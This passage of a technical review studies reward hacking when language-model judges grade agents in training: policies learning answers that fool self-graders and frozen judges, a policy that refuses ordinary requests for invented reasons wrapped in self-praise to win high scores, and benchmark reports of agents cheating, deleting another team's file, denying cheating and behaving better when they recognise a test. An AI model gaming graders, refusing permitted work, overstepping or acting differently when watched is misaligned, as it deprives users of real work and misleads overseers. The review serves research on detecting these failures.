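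The gap can't be larger than 1 − accuracy, because the judge can't wrongly accept more answers than are wrong. This limit helps explain where the problem was severe. Zhou had prevented the policy from reasoning before it answered, to keep its accuracy low. When the policy could reason, its accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions on which the model was already 89% accurate, the judge slightly understated its accuracy.

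The main result therefore comes from easy mathematics with an artificial handicap, but search agents often have low accuracy without one. The exact-match agents that Zhao and colleagues trained answered about half their test questions correctly, leaving many wrong answers that a judge could accept.

Zhou proposes a risk score that a developer can compute before training. It is the starting false-positive rate multiplied by (1 − accuracy), which for the main experiment is 0.651 × 0.791, or about 0.51. If the judge accepts nearly all right answers, the score almost equals the gap between the agent's self-graded score and its accuracy before training. Llama-3.1-8B judges its own answers more strictly, with a starting false-positive rate of 0.13, and it had less of a problem, as the score suggested.

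The score is less reliable for comparing Qwen3 models of different sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest score of the four, about 0.30, because its judge was the strictest at the start, but its final gap was the second largest, at 0.62. The 14-billion-parameter model had a score of 0.35 and a final gap of 0.53. An agent can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses during training even if the judge rarely makes mistakes on answers from before training, so a low starting false-positive rate isn't much of a guarantee.

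### Other judges accept the same mistakes

Zhou gave the answers to judges from other model families and to larger Qwen models, which would reject them if the policy had learned tricks that worked only on its own weights. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted before and after one round of training, in the seed with the smallest effect.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
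| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 0.438 | 0.552 |

Every judge accepted wrong answers at a higher rate, including judges not used in training. The rate rose least for Llama, so some of what the policy learned was probably specific to Qwen.

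Requiring three judges to agree helped very little. If their errors were independent, they would all accept about 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%, of the wrong answers after training. They accepted 55%, barely less than the 56.8% Llama accepted on its own. Zhou's explanation is that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so if one accepts a wrong answer, the others probably will too. Changing the voting rule only changes how plausible an answer has to look to be accepted. This argument assumes that the judges rely only on plausibility. A judge with access to a relevant fact, whether from training or a search, might reject a wrong answer that looked plausible.

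Using the three-judge vote as the training reward was even worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in this reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first tried telling the judge to solve the problem independently and to reject the answer if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. It apparently did little independent solving when it could see the policy's answer.

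The remedy that worked was to make the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. This cut the false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012 on the 128-question sample, although the judge could still see the policy's answer throughout. On a sample that small, 0.012 means the judge accepted roughly one wrong answer, but Zhou got almost the same rate on all 1,319 questions by hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished. That version still accepted 97% of right answers.

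A judge that reaches its answer independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate. The judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should be at most about 7%. Strictly, this limit should use the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong, which are likely to be harder. But the observed rate of 71.9% is so far above 7% that the judge must have been influenced by the answer it was shown.

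Zhou then trained the policy with the hidden-answer version as the reward. Across three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so acceptance did not inflate, but accuracy did not rise either. This is weak evidence about a longer run, because the training was short and even rewards based on the true answers raised accuracy by only 0.03 in the same set-up.

A second set of experiments trained Gemma-3-12B with its own verdicts as the reward. Acceptance rose clearly in three of five seeds, for example from 0.656 to 0.863, without a gain in accuracy. Zhou then used Qwen3-4B to solve the problems independently, and acceptance tracked accuracy closely in all three seeds tested, though in one of them acceptance hadn't inflated under the original judge either. The independent solver could also reason and had 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256 for its verdict, so some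 of the improvement may come from having room to do the arithmetic.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

A judge that answers the question before grading uses its own answer as the reference. If that answer is wrong, policies that make the same mistake get higher rewards.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found this in small programming tasks. A model wrote 96 candidate programs over twelve rounds, each building on the highest-scoring programs so far. The score combined visible tests with the opinion of a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured whether the programs worked.

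One task was to merge overlapping intervals. With an ordinary judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for giving full marks. When the judge had to solve the task first, no program that failed the hidden tests scored highly.

Another task was to read durations written as text. The judge's own program accepted some badly formed input, and making the judge answer first raised the number of wrongly rewarded programs from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. In one of these runs, the final programs passed 0.667 of the hidden tests, exactly the same share as the judge's solution. The study covered only four tasks, and the judge could make mistakes on only two of them. Zhou found something similar in a larger programming experiment, where answering first helped judges with 8 billion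 parameters but made a judge with 1.7 billion worse.

Zhou's mathematics experiment was especially favorable to the rule because the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, which couldn't reason first, solved about 20%. A self-grader normally has no such lead. If the judge and the policy share weights and work under the same conditions, the judge's answer is one more sample from the policy, so an answer that the policy gives with probability *p* earns an average reward of *p*. Suppose the policy gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. The wrong answer earns 0.5 on average and the right one 0.3, so training makes the policy more likely to give the wrong answer.

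One way to let a model grade itself is to reward it for agreeing with its own most common answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), this majority-vote reward raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 1.5 points, compared with 4.5 points for rewarding agreement with other models and 5.5 for rewarding agreement with the true answers. A 7-billion-parameter model gained considerably more from its own majority vote, so the method can work when the model is right often enough. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found only one combination of model and subject in which performance stayed stable with this reward. In one of the others, the reward rose sharply and performance then fell. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

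### Answering first in search

Neither Zhou nor Gozel tested a search agent. A judge can work out a sum from the problem alone, but it has to search to answer a question about an obscure record distributor. It would probably use the same index as the policy and might write similar queries.

In the "Revenge" example, the judge would search for the single's distributor, find the passage about the mixtape and answer "San Francisco", just as the policy did. The judge hasn't seen the policy's answer, so it is independent in the sense Zhou's rule requires. But both answers depend on the same passage, so if that passage is misleading, the judge will confirm the error.

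The limit on false positives is also much weaker in search. If the judge can answer only half the questions, its false-positive rate could be as high as 50%, and higher on the questions that the policy gets wrong. In mathematics, the actual rate may stay well below the limit because two solvers can make different mistakes and get different numbers, but in search, a misleading page tends to lead every reader to the same wrong answer.

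More searching won't necessarily fix this. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) points out that if a judge misreads a passage it already has, a second search adds work without correcting the error. *CoVeR* (2026) tested whether a second signal that takes little compute could catch a verifier's mistakes, and found no usable sign of them. Both signals depended on how similar the claim was to the evidence, so evidence that led to an error in one tended to do the same in the other. The verifier made only a couple of dozen mistakes, so the result is suggestive at best.

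*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test in search. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with Dr. Zero, the self-play method in which a proposer writes questions and answers from documents. They then used GPT-6 Astra to check the stored answers and the solver's answers against the documents. In the first round, the solver agreed with a wrong stored answer in less than 0.5% of cases. By the third round, this rose to 6.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.8% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

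Chen and colleagues had the same model answer each question again, three times with the source document and three times without it. The model never saw the proposer's answer. If the two sets agreed, they stored the majority answer. Otherwise, they dropped the question. This is much like Zhou's rule, except that it checks the training questions instead of the policy's final answers. This check reduced agreement on wrong answers only slightly, to 5.7% and 7.2%, and nearly doubled the computing budget. For the smaller model, the share of stored answers that were correct didn't change.

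Changing which documents the evaluator had learned from helped more. Chen and colleagues split the documents into two groups and trained a separate solver on questions from each. They used each solver to score new questions from the other group. Agreement on wrong answers fell to 3.0% and 3.7%. Average accuracy on seven search benchmarks was 8.8 and 8.4 points higher than with ordinary Dr. Zero, while answering again had added less than one point. Using a separate solver trained on the same documents didn't help, so the benefit came from keeping the evaluator away from the answers it would otherwise have repeated. The two solvers still started from the same model and could find the same misleading pages.

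Self-made rewards can nevertheless produce much better search agents. In *SearchMaster*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on questions it wrote itself, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the verifier. The verifier checked that the documents the model had read when writing each question supported the answer stored with it, and removed questions it could answer without searching. It then compared the model's answers during training with the stored ones. Average accuracy on six search benchmarks rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 9-billion-parameter model, and from 51.3% to 62.5% for a 27-billion-parameter model.

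## Using a frozen external judge as the reward

A frozen external judge is a separate model whose weights don't change during training. Like self-grading, it can work without reference answers. But updates to the policy can't make the judge more lenient, because the two models share no weights, and the judge's scores stay comparable over the run.

Freezing the judge doesn't fix its false-positive rate, because that rate also depends on which wrong answers the policy gives. Suppose the wrong answers fall into several kinds. If kind *k* makes up a share *q*ₖ of them and the judge accepts it at a rate *a*ₖ, then

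false-positive rate = *q*₁*a*₁ + *q*₂*a*₂ + …

Freezing the judge fixes how often it accepts each kind of wrong answer, but training changes how common each kind is. Suppose 20% of the wrong answers are tidy solutions with one slip, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, and 80% are muddled, which it accepts 5% of the time. The false-positive rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. GRPO reinforces the tidy ones, so they become more common. If the shares swap, the false-positive rate rises to 0.73, even though the judge hasn't changed.

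### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

In October 2026, Wang measured how fast and how far this goes. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Each was first trained on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, the school mathematics dataset that Zhou also used, and then trained with GRPO on 5,473 other problems, with eight attempts at each. Before GRPO, the two policies solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Wang formed twelve pairs from these policies and eight frozen judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and ran each pair with two to four random seeds.

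The judge had to say in one word, yes or no, whether the solution's final answer was correct. If *G* is the judge's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no", the reward was

1 / (1 + e^−(*aG* + *b*))

Wang fitted *a* and *b* to answers from before training so that the reward would roughly match the chance that such an answer was right. The match may not hold once the policy changes. The solution that added 5, 8 and 28 pictures to get 31 came from step 57 of a run and received a reward of 0.82.

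Some judges accept far more wrong answers than others from the start, which makes a plain rise in the false-positive rate hard to compare. Wang therefore used the fooled fraction:

*h* = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

Here FPR₀ is the judge's false-positive rate before training and FPR is its rate now. *h* is 0 if the rate hasn't changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. When the Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters graded the smaller policy, its false-positive rate rose from 0.161 to about 0.47, so *h* was (0.47 − 0.161) / (1 − 0.161), or about 0.37. This means the rate rose about 37% of the way from its starting value to 1.

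The table shows five of the pairs, each averaged over four runs. The onset is the first step at which *h* is at least 0.3 in two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of *h* over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | FPR before | FPR, steps 101–150 | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.265 | 0.86 | 17 | 0.82 |
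| Qwen 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.161 | 0.47 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.218 | 0.54 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.282 | 0.76 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.268 | 0.89 | 17 | 0.85 |

Even the best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end. With the Qwen 3B judge, the smaller policy reached the onset after only about 1,100 attempts, at 64 attempts per step.

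Most of the wrong answers that fooled a judge contained ordinary mistakes. Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers scored as fooling a judge, 20 from each of eleven pairs. The first error was a wrong plan in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. These answers were shorter than the wrong answers the judges rejected, so the policies hadn't learned to pad them. A few were actually right but had been counted as wrong because the software that extracted the final number misread them. Correcting for this lowers the larger policy's plateau with the Qwen 7B judge from 0.41 to 0.37 and barely changes the others.

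### What happened to accuracy

Averaged over seeds, no policy-judge pair gained more than 0.04 in held-out accuracy at any point in training. Accuracy ended where it began with the Qwen 7B judge and fell with weaker judges. With the Qwen 1.5B judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09, while the share of its held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 68% to nearly all.

Flat accuracy doesn't prove that the judge was at fault, since a short run might not improve accuracy even with a perfect grader. Wang checked this by repeating the recipe with the true labels as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054 on 500 held-out problems, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.096, so the judges seem to have prevented a modest gain for that policy. The smaller policy's accuracy rose by only 0.022, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the Qwen 7B judge is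 weak evidence about that judge. The steep falls under weak judges are stronger evidence, because the smaller policy's accuracy stayed at about 0.32 when it trained on true labels.

With the Qwen 3B judge, the larger policy's true accuracy on sampled answers did rise, by 0.23 in the first 50 steps. Sampling, which is also used during training, draws each token at random from the policy's predicted probabilities. The held-out tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and there accuracy rose by only 0.035, which is within the noise. The policy was mostly becoming more consistent in giving answers it already preferred. The same happened early on with true labels, so it isn't a sign of a bad judge. But a developer whose hidden check scored only the training rollouts would have seen healthy progress while the judge was accepting more and more wrong answers.

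### Choosing a judge

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less. Over the twelve pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and plateau was −0.69, where −1 would mean that a higher AUC always went with a lower plateau. The 95% interval, −0.94 to −0.14, is too narrow because it treats the pairs as independent, when many share a judge or a policy.

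Within each family, the larger judge did better. For the smaller policy, the plateau was 0.98 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.82 with the 3-billion one and 0.37 with the 7-billion one. Size was a poor guide across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same policy. The Qwen judge was the hardest of the three to fool even though it comes from the policy's own family, so picking an unrelated judge didn't help by itself either.

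AUC ranked these three judges correctly, but their AUCs differed by less than 0.06 while the plateau more than doubled. So AUC may be useful for choosing between judges, but these results don't give a value above which a judge is safe. Judges with almost the same AUC can also have very different plateaus. When grading the larger policy, a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge both had an AUC of about 0.70, but their plateaus were 0.80 and 0.98.

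Wang also tried to find a better predictor. Over the first eight pairs, a statistic based on how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with the judge's raw score ranked the plateaus more accurately than AUC did. Wang committed to that statistic in writing, then tested it on three judges that hadn't been used to choose it. AUC ranked all three correctly and missed their plateaus by 0.095 on average, while the new statistic got two of the three comparisons between judges right and missed by 0.188. A random guess would rank three judges correctly one time in six, so the test doesn't establish much in AUC's favor, but it does show that a predictor chosen on eight cases can easily do worse on new ones.

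### Is it the judge, or the gap between judge and policy?

Perhaps a judge's quality matters less than how much better it is than the policy. If so, every frozen judge becomes easier to fool as training succeeds, because the policy improves and the judge doesn't. But if the judge's own quality matters more, a good judge might stay reliable through a long run.

Wang measured the gap as logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x* / (1 − *x*). The smaller policy with the Qwen 3B judge has a gap of 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. The larger policy with the Qwen 7B judge has a gap of 1.93 − 0.45, or about 1.49 before rounding. If the gap determined the time to onset, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long as the larger one. Instead, it reached the onset about 2.6 times sooner and had twice the plateau. A second comparison of this kind, also chosen in advance,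 had a similar result.

This counts against the simplest version of the gap theory, but twelve pairs are too few to settle the matter. Onset had a correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals include zero. The interval for the difference between the two correlations also reaches zero, as does the corresponding interval for plateaus. The measures are hard to separate because the gap is the logit of AUC minus a constant for each policy, and there were only two policies.

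The experiments also barely test the case that matters most for the theory, a judge weaker than the policy. In eleven of the twelve pairs, the judge was at least as large as the policy. In the other, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge was hardly weaker at the task, solving 58.5% of the held-out problems while the larger policy solved 61%. Wang cites Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), who trained policies against a weaker frozen judge and found that hacking was faster when the judge was weaker still. That fits either theory, because weakening the judge lowers both its quality and the gap.

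### Judges that reason first

Wang's judges had to answer in a single word, and a judge that can reason before scoring might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using general instructions, such as requests for essays, that have no single right answer. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as a "gold-standard" judge whose scores stood in for true quality. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first, and most of those had learned to do so by imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

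Liu and colleagues then used the small judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and kept the gold judge for evaluation. The policies eventually got nearly the maximum score from the judge they trained against. The gold judge's scores for them depended on the kind of small judge used in training, as the table shows. Agreement is measured on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

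| Small judge | Agreement with the gold judge before policy training | Gold judge's scores for the policies at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores immediately | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, scores immediately, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasons, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasons, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasons, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

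Higher agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses didn't guarantee a better policy. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter one that scored immediately, but only the policies trained with the reasoning judge scored well with the gold judge. Among judges that scored immediately, larger ones only delayed the hacking, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it. The best 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens per verdict, and versions trained to write about 200 or 40 tokens led to weaker policies on average, with the worst hacking at 40. Reasoning at this length takes a lot of compute, and Liu and colleagues used as many GPUs to run the reasoning judge as to train the policy.

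The high scores were misleading. The researchers read 100 responses from a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters and found that every one refused an ordinary request for an invented reason and surrounded the refusal with claims that the response was good. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still gave such responses high scores.

The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy won 89.6% of the comparisons on creative-writing questions, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compares two responses at a time, won 90.8% and 86.2% respectively, close to the scores of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models.

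The most likely explanation is that the reasoning judges had learned to grade as the gold judge does, mistakes included, so any weakness a policy found in the small judge was probably a weakness in the gold judge too. Consistent with this, policies trained against the judge that never saw the gold judge's reasoning learned to fool it in ways that didn't work on the gold judge. The finding therefore favors reasoning judges only as better imitations of a stronger judge, and they are no harder to fool than that judge.

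The gold judge gave no rewards during policy training, so its scores should have exposed the problem. They did with the other small judges, but not with this one. A hidden check can fail along with the reward judge if it is another language model that grades on general impression, much as the three judges on Zhou's panel failed together.

### Judges that see the reference answer

A frozen model that sees the reference answer can still be fooled. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of verifier for mathematics, both of which see the reference answer. Rule-based verifiers are programs that check whether two expressions match. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest dataset, for example because an answer used different units. They rejected more correct answers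 from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule.

Huang and colleagues therefore added a small language model that rechecked every answer the rules rejected. On the dataset they used for training, about 30% of the answers this model accepted were wrong. Even so, a policy with 7 billion parameters averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone, though training took about a quarter longer. A fairly inaccurate judge can evidently be useful if a strict rule settles most cases first.

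The researchers then tried to improve the judge by training it to verify answers. On answers the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, averaged over four datasets. But the policy trained with it reached only 55.6% at its best checkpoint. Huang and colleagues found that some verifiers trained this way were easier to hack than models without such training, even though they classified a fixed set of answers more accurately. This limits Wang's finding about AUC. Wang tested only general-purpose models with no special training as judges, and says the result applies only to those.

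Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers on meaningless text, such as garbled characters. This text easily fooled every verifier that writes out its reasoning. Verifiers that give a verdict directly were notably more robust, and Huang and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they trained a policy with one. Liu and colleagues' findings seem to point the other way, but their judges graded essays, which have no reference answer to match. Matching an answer to a reference takes little reasoning, so writing some out may mostly add chances for error. For search agents, this suggests that a direct verdict may be enough when there is a reference answer, though none of these experiments tested that.

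### How far the small experiments carry

The basic mechanism doesn't depend on model size. A policy can exploit any frozen judge that accepts some wrong answers more readily than others, as long as the policy can produce those answers. The speeds and plateaus may not hold in other settings, because Wang used one dataset, one prompt and runs of 150 to 250 steps, with policies far smaller than those in current products. A frontier model would make very few mistakes as a judge of school mathematics, so a policy would have far fewer errors to exploit.

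A large judge may still be unsafe on a harder task. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the Llama policy, with 8 billion parameters, fooled both GPT-4.1 and a gold judge with about 120 billion. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policy had found a strategy that worked. A trial of 200 steps would probably have missed this. For the same reason, Wang's plateaus may not be permanent, and with the Llama 3B judge the fooled fraction was still rising after step 150.

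The effect of a more capable policy is less clear. It would get more answers right, leaving fewer wrong ones to reinforce, but it might also find mistakes that are more convincing to the judge. Wang compared two policy sizes and got mixed results, and the comparison can't rule out a sudden change at some larger size.

Search differs from both mathematics and essays. On obscure questions, a judge that can't look anything up could have an AUC close to chance. However, a short answer leaves little room for persuasion, so the policy can only learn which names sound plausible. A frozen judge that can run its own searches may do better, as the fixed copy of the starting model did for Sun and colleagues.

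### The report that the newest models cheat less

A frozen judge would be a smaller worry if newer models were simply less inclined to exploit a grader. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), published in December on the technology site TechRadar, reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026.

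Gray Swan tested 20 models and gave each a reward-hacking score, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while two of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, against 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score, 62.8%. The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models means little, but chance can't explain the difference between 4% and 60%.

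Cheating here includes more than exploiting a grader. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent freed up storage by deleting a file another team was using. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The scores depend heavily on the tasks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. MIRI's review of that year's cases, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of attempts on one early set of tasks. It also reports that on BrowseComp, a search benchmark of hard research questions, the same model sometimes worked out which test it was taking and found the answers online.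 These were mostly older models and different tests, so the findings don't contradict Gray Swan's results, but they make it risky to treat a low score as a general property of a model.

Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) placed Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of an agent behavior benchmark. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, if the effect is general, some low cheating scores partly reflect how easily a model recognizes a test.

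Even a perfectly accurate score from Gray Swan wouldn't measure what Wang studied, because Gray Swan tested finished models and didn't train them against a judge. Wang's policies made ordinary mistakes in school mathematics, which an observer wouldn't call cheating, and GRPO increased the frequency of the mistakes that the judge accepted. A model that never tampers with a test could therefore develop the same problem under the same training.

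## Adding a reward for evidence

Most of the graders described so far score only the final answer. An evidence reward also scores the passages an agent finds, or the notes it makes from them. Developers add one for two main reasons.

Hard questions often produce no training signal. If the policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight rollouts in a group fail. GRPO then makes no update, even if one rollout found the right page but misread it and the others never reached it. A score for evidence would rank that rollout above the rest.

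The other problem is that agents can answer from memory. Zhao and colleagues' exact-match agent earned full reward on many questions whose supporting documents weren't in the index. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case, in which the agent settles on an answer from memory and searches only to confirm it. If the remembered answer is wrong, the agent may ignore the passage that would have corrected it.

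But an evidence reward needs a grader too, and the policy can learn to satisfy that grader without finding good evidence.

### Looking for the answer in the agent's notes

A string match is the cheapest grader. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, have the policy write short notes after each search. The reward for a correctly formatted rollout depends on the F1 score of its final answer:

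- If F1 is above 0, the reward is F1, plus 0.1 if the agent searched.
- If F1 is 0 but the notes contain the reference answer, the reward is 0.2.
- Otherwise the reward is 0.

The 0.2 reward for evidence matters most when every answer in the group is wrong. This is roughly what a designer would want, since the answer reward can't distinguish between the rollouts in that case. Suppose one of four rollouts scores 0.2 for good notes and the others score 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the rollout with good notes gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as it would get for a reward of 1. If one of the other rollouts had answered correctly and scored 1.1, the advantage of the rollout with good notes would be about −0.27.

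The notes can contain the right answer without containing any evidence for it. If a question asks where somebody was born, the agent can list ten likely cities in its notes and collect 0.2 whenever one of them is right. If it asks which of two films came out first, notes that name both films always contain the answer. The 0.1 for searching is even easier to earn, because the agent only has to run one throwaway query before answering from memory.

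Zhong and colleagues tested how much the evidence reward contributes, using a 3-billion-parameter model on seven datasets. The full method averaged 37.30% exact match. Keeping the notes but removing their reward gave 36.45%, which was even lower than the 36.89% from removing both. These differences are small compared with the 3 to 5 points that Jayadas and colleagues saw from changing the random seed, although Jayadas and colleagues used a smaller model. The reward helped mainly on questions that need a single fact, where it added 1.7 points, compared with 0.2 on questions that need several.

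The full method scored about 5 points higher than Search-R1, but most of that lead must come from its other parts. One part branches a rollout when a search result makes the reference answer much more likely under the policy. Others are hints to stop repeating a query or to consider what is missing.

### Comparing the next step with and without the passages

Guo and colleagues call their method CIPO. It rewards the agent for letting what it reads affect what it does next. After a search, the policy writes some reasoning and another query. CIPO computes how likely that step was with the retrieved passages visible, then again with them masked:

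*s* = [log *P*(next step | passages visible) − log *P*(next step | passages masked)] / *m*

Here *m* is the number of tokens in the step. Masking leaves the text unchanged but prevents the tokens of the next step from attending to the passages. If a 20-token step has a log-probability of −12 with the passages visible and −30 with them masked, *s* is 18/20, or 0.9. A score near 0 means the agent would probably have done the same thing without reading the passages.

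The version of the policy that produced the rollouts is also the grader. CIPO computes *s* without the reference answer, whereas IGPO rewards a search for making that answer more likely. CIPO needs no extra model, and the second scoring pass lengthened each training step by only 5% to 9%.

The score measures how much a step relies on a passage, regardless of whether the agent should rely on it. In the "Revenge" rollout, the agent read about a mixtape and then searched for the location of Empire Distribution. The agent is far more likely to produce the name Empire with that passage visible, so the step would earn a high score even though the passage was about the wrong release.

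Guo and colleagues show that the expected score, before division by length, is the KL divergence between the policy's next-step distributions with and without the passages. The policy can therefore raise its reward by making its behavior depend more on the passages in any way. Probably the easiest way is to restate them, because copied words are very likely when the passage is visible and usually unlikely when it is masked. An agent could learn to copy whatever the search returns, even if it is irrelevant.

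The experiments are consistent with this. The table shows results for two Qwen2.5 models trained with the answer reward, the evidence reward or both. The last two columns give the share of rollouts whose reasoning depended on passages that support the reference answer and the share whose reasoning depended on irrelevant or misleading passages.

| Model | Reward | Average F1 | Used supporting passages | Used irrelevant passages |
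|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Answer only | 33.6 | 18.6% | 12.4% |
| 3B | Evidence only | 39.3 | 43.8% | 31.7% |
| 3B | Both | 45.6 | 55.2% | 10.6% |
| 7B | Answer only | 37.2 | 21.9% | 11.3% |
| 7B | Evidence only | 43.0 | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| 7B | Both | 50.4 | 60.7% | 9.1% |

With the evidence reward alone, both models used more evidence of every kind. Adding the answer reward brought the use of irrelevant passages back down, presumably because relying on them led to wrong answers.

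The F1 gains are probably smaller than they appear in the table. The answer-only scores are identical to those Guo and colleagues give for Search-R1 on every dataset. In a separate comparison of training algorithms, they report an F1 of 42.9 for plain GRPO with the 7B model. If that run used only the answer reward, as it seems to have, the evidence reward alone gained almost nothing over it, and the two rewards together gained 7.5 points instead of 13.2.

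They also varied which text CIPO masked, always keeping the answer reward. The 3B model's F1 was 34.5 when CIPO masked only the irrelevant passages, which rewards the agent for depending on them. It was 38.2 when CIPO masked a random stretch of text, 44.8 with only the supporting passages and 45.6 with everything the search returned. So the method doesn't seem to need labels for which passages are useful, as long as the answer reward is there to favor the useful ones.

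Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the rollouts to see whether the agents still relied on memory. It classed 70.2% of the rollouts with correct answers as driven by evidence after CIPO, compared with 59.4% after IGPO. Some of this difference could come from how the reasoning is worded, since an agent that often restates its passages will look as if it relies on them.

### A frozen model that reads the evidence

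Another way to test evidence is to give it to a different model and see if that model can answer the question. R-Search does this with a frozen model from another family:

evidence reward = score of the frozen model's answer, given the question and the agent's evidence

The score comes from comparing the frozen model's answer with the reference answer. The frozen model only has to read and answer, not judge whether the answer is right, so its task is easier than that of the frozen judges Wang tested. A convincing note that leads it to a wrong answer gets no reward.

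The main weakness is that the frozen model may already know the answer. It can then answer correctly from useless evidence, and the agent gets the credit. A method called s3 (2025) reduces this problem by subtracting a baseline, which is what the same frozen model scores with ordinary retrieval:

evidence reward = score with the agent's evidence − score with ordinary retrieval

If the model already knows the answer, both scores are high and the difference is close to 0. The same happens if one ordinary search is enough to answer the question, so the agent earns reward only for searching better than the baseline.

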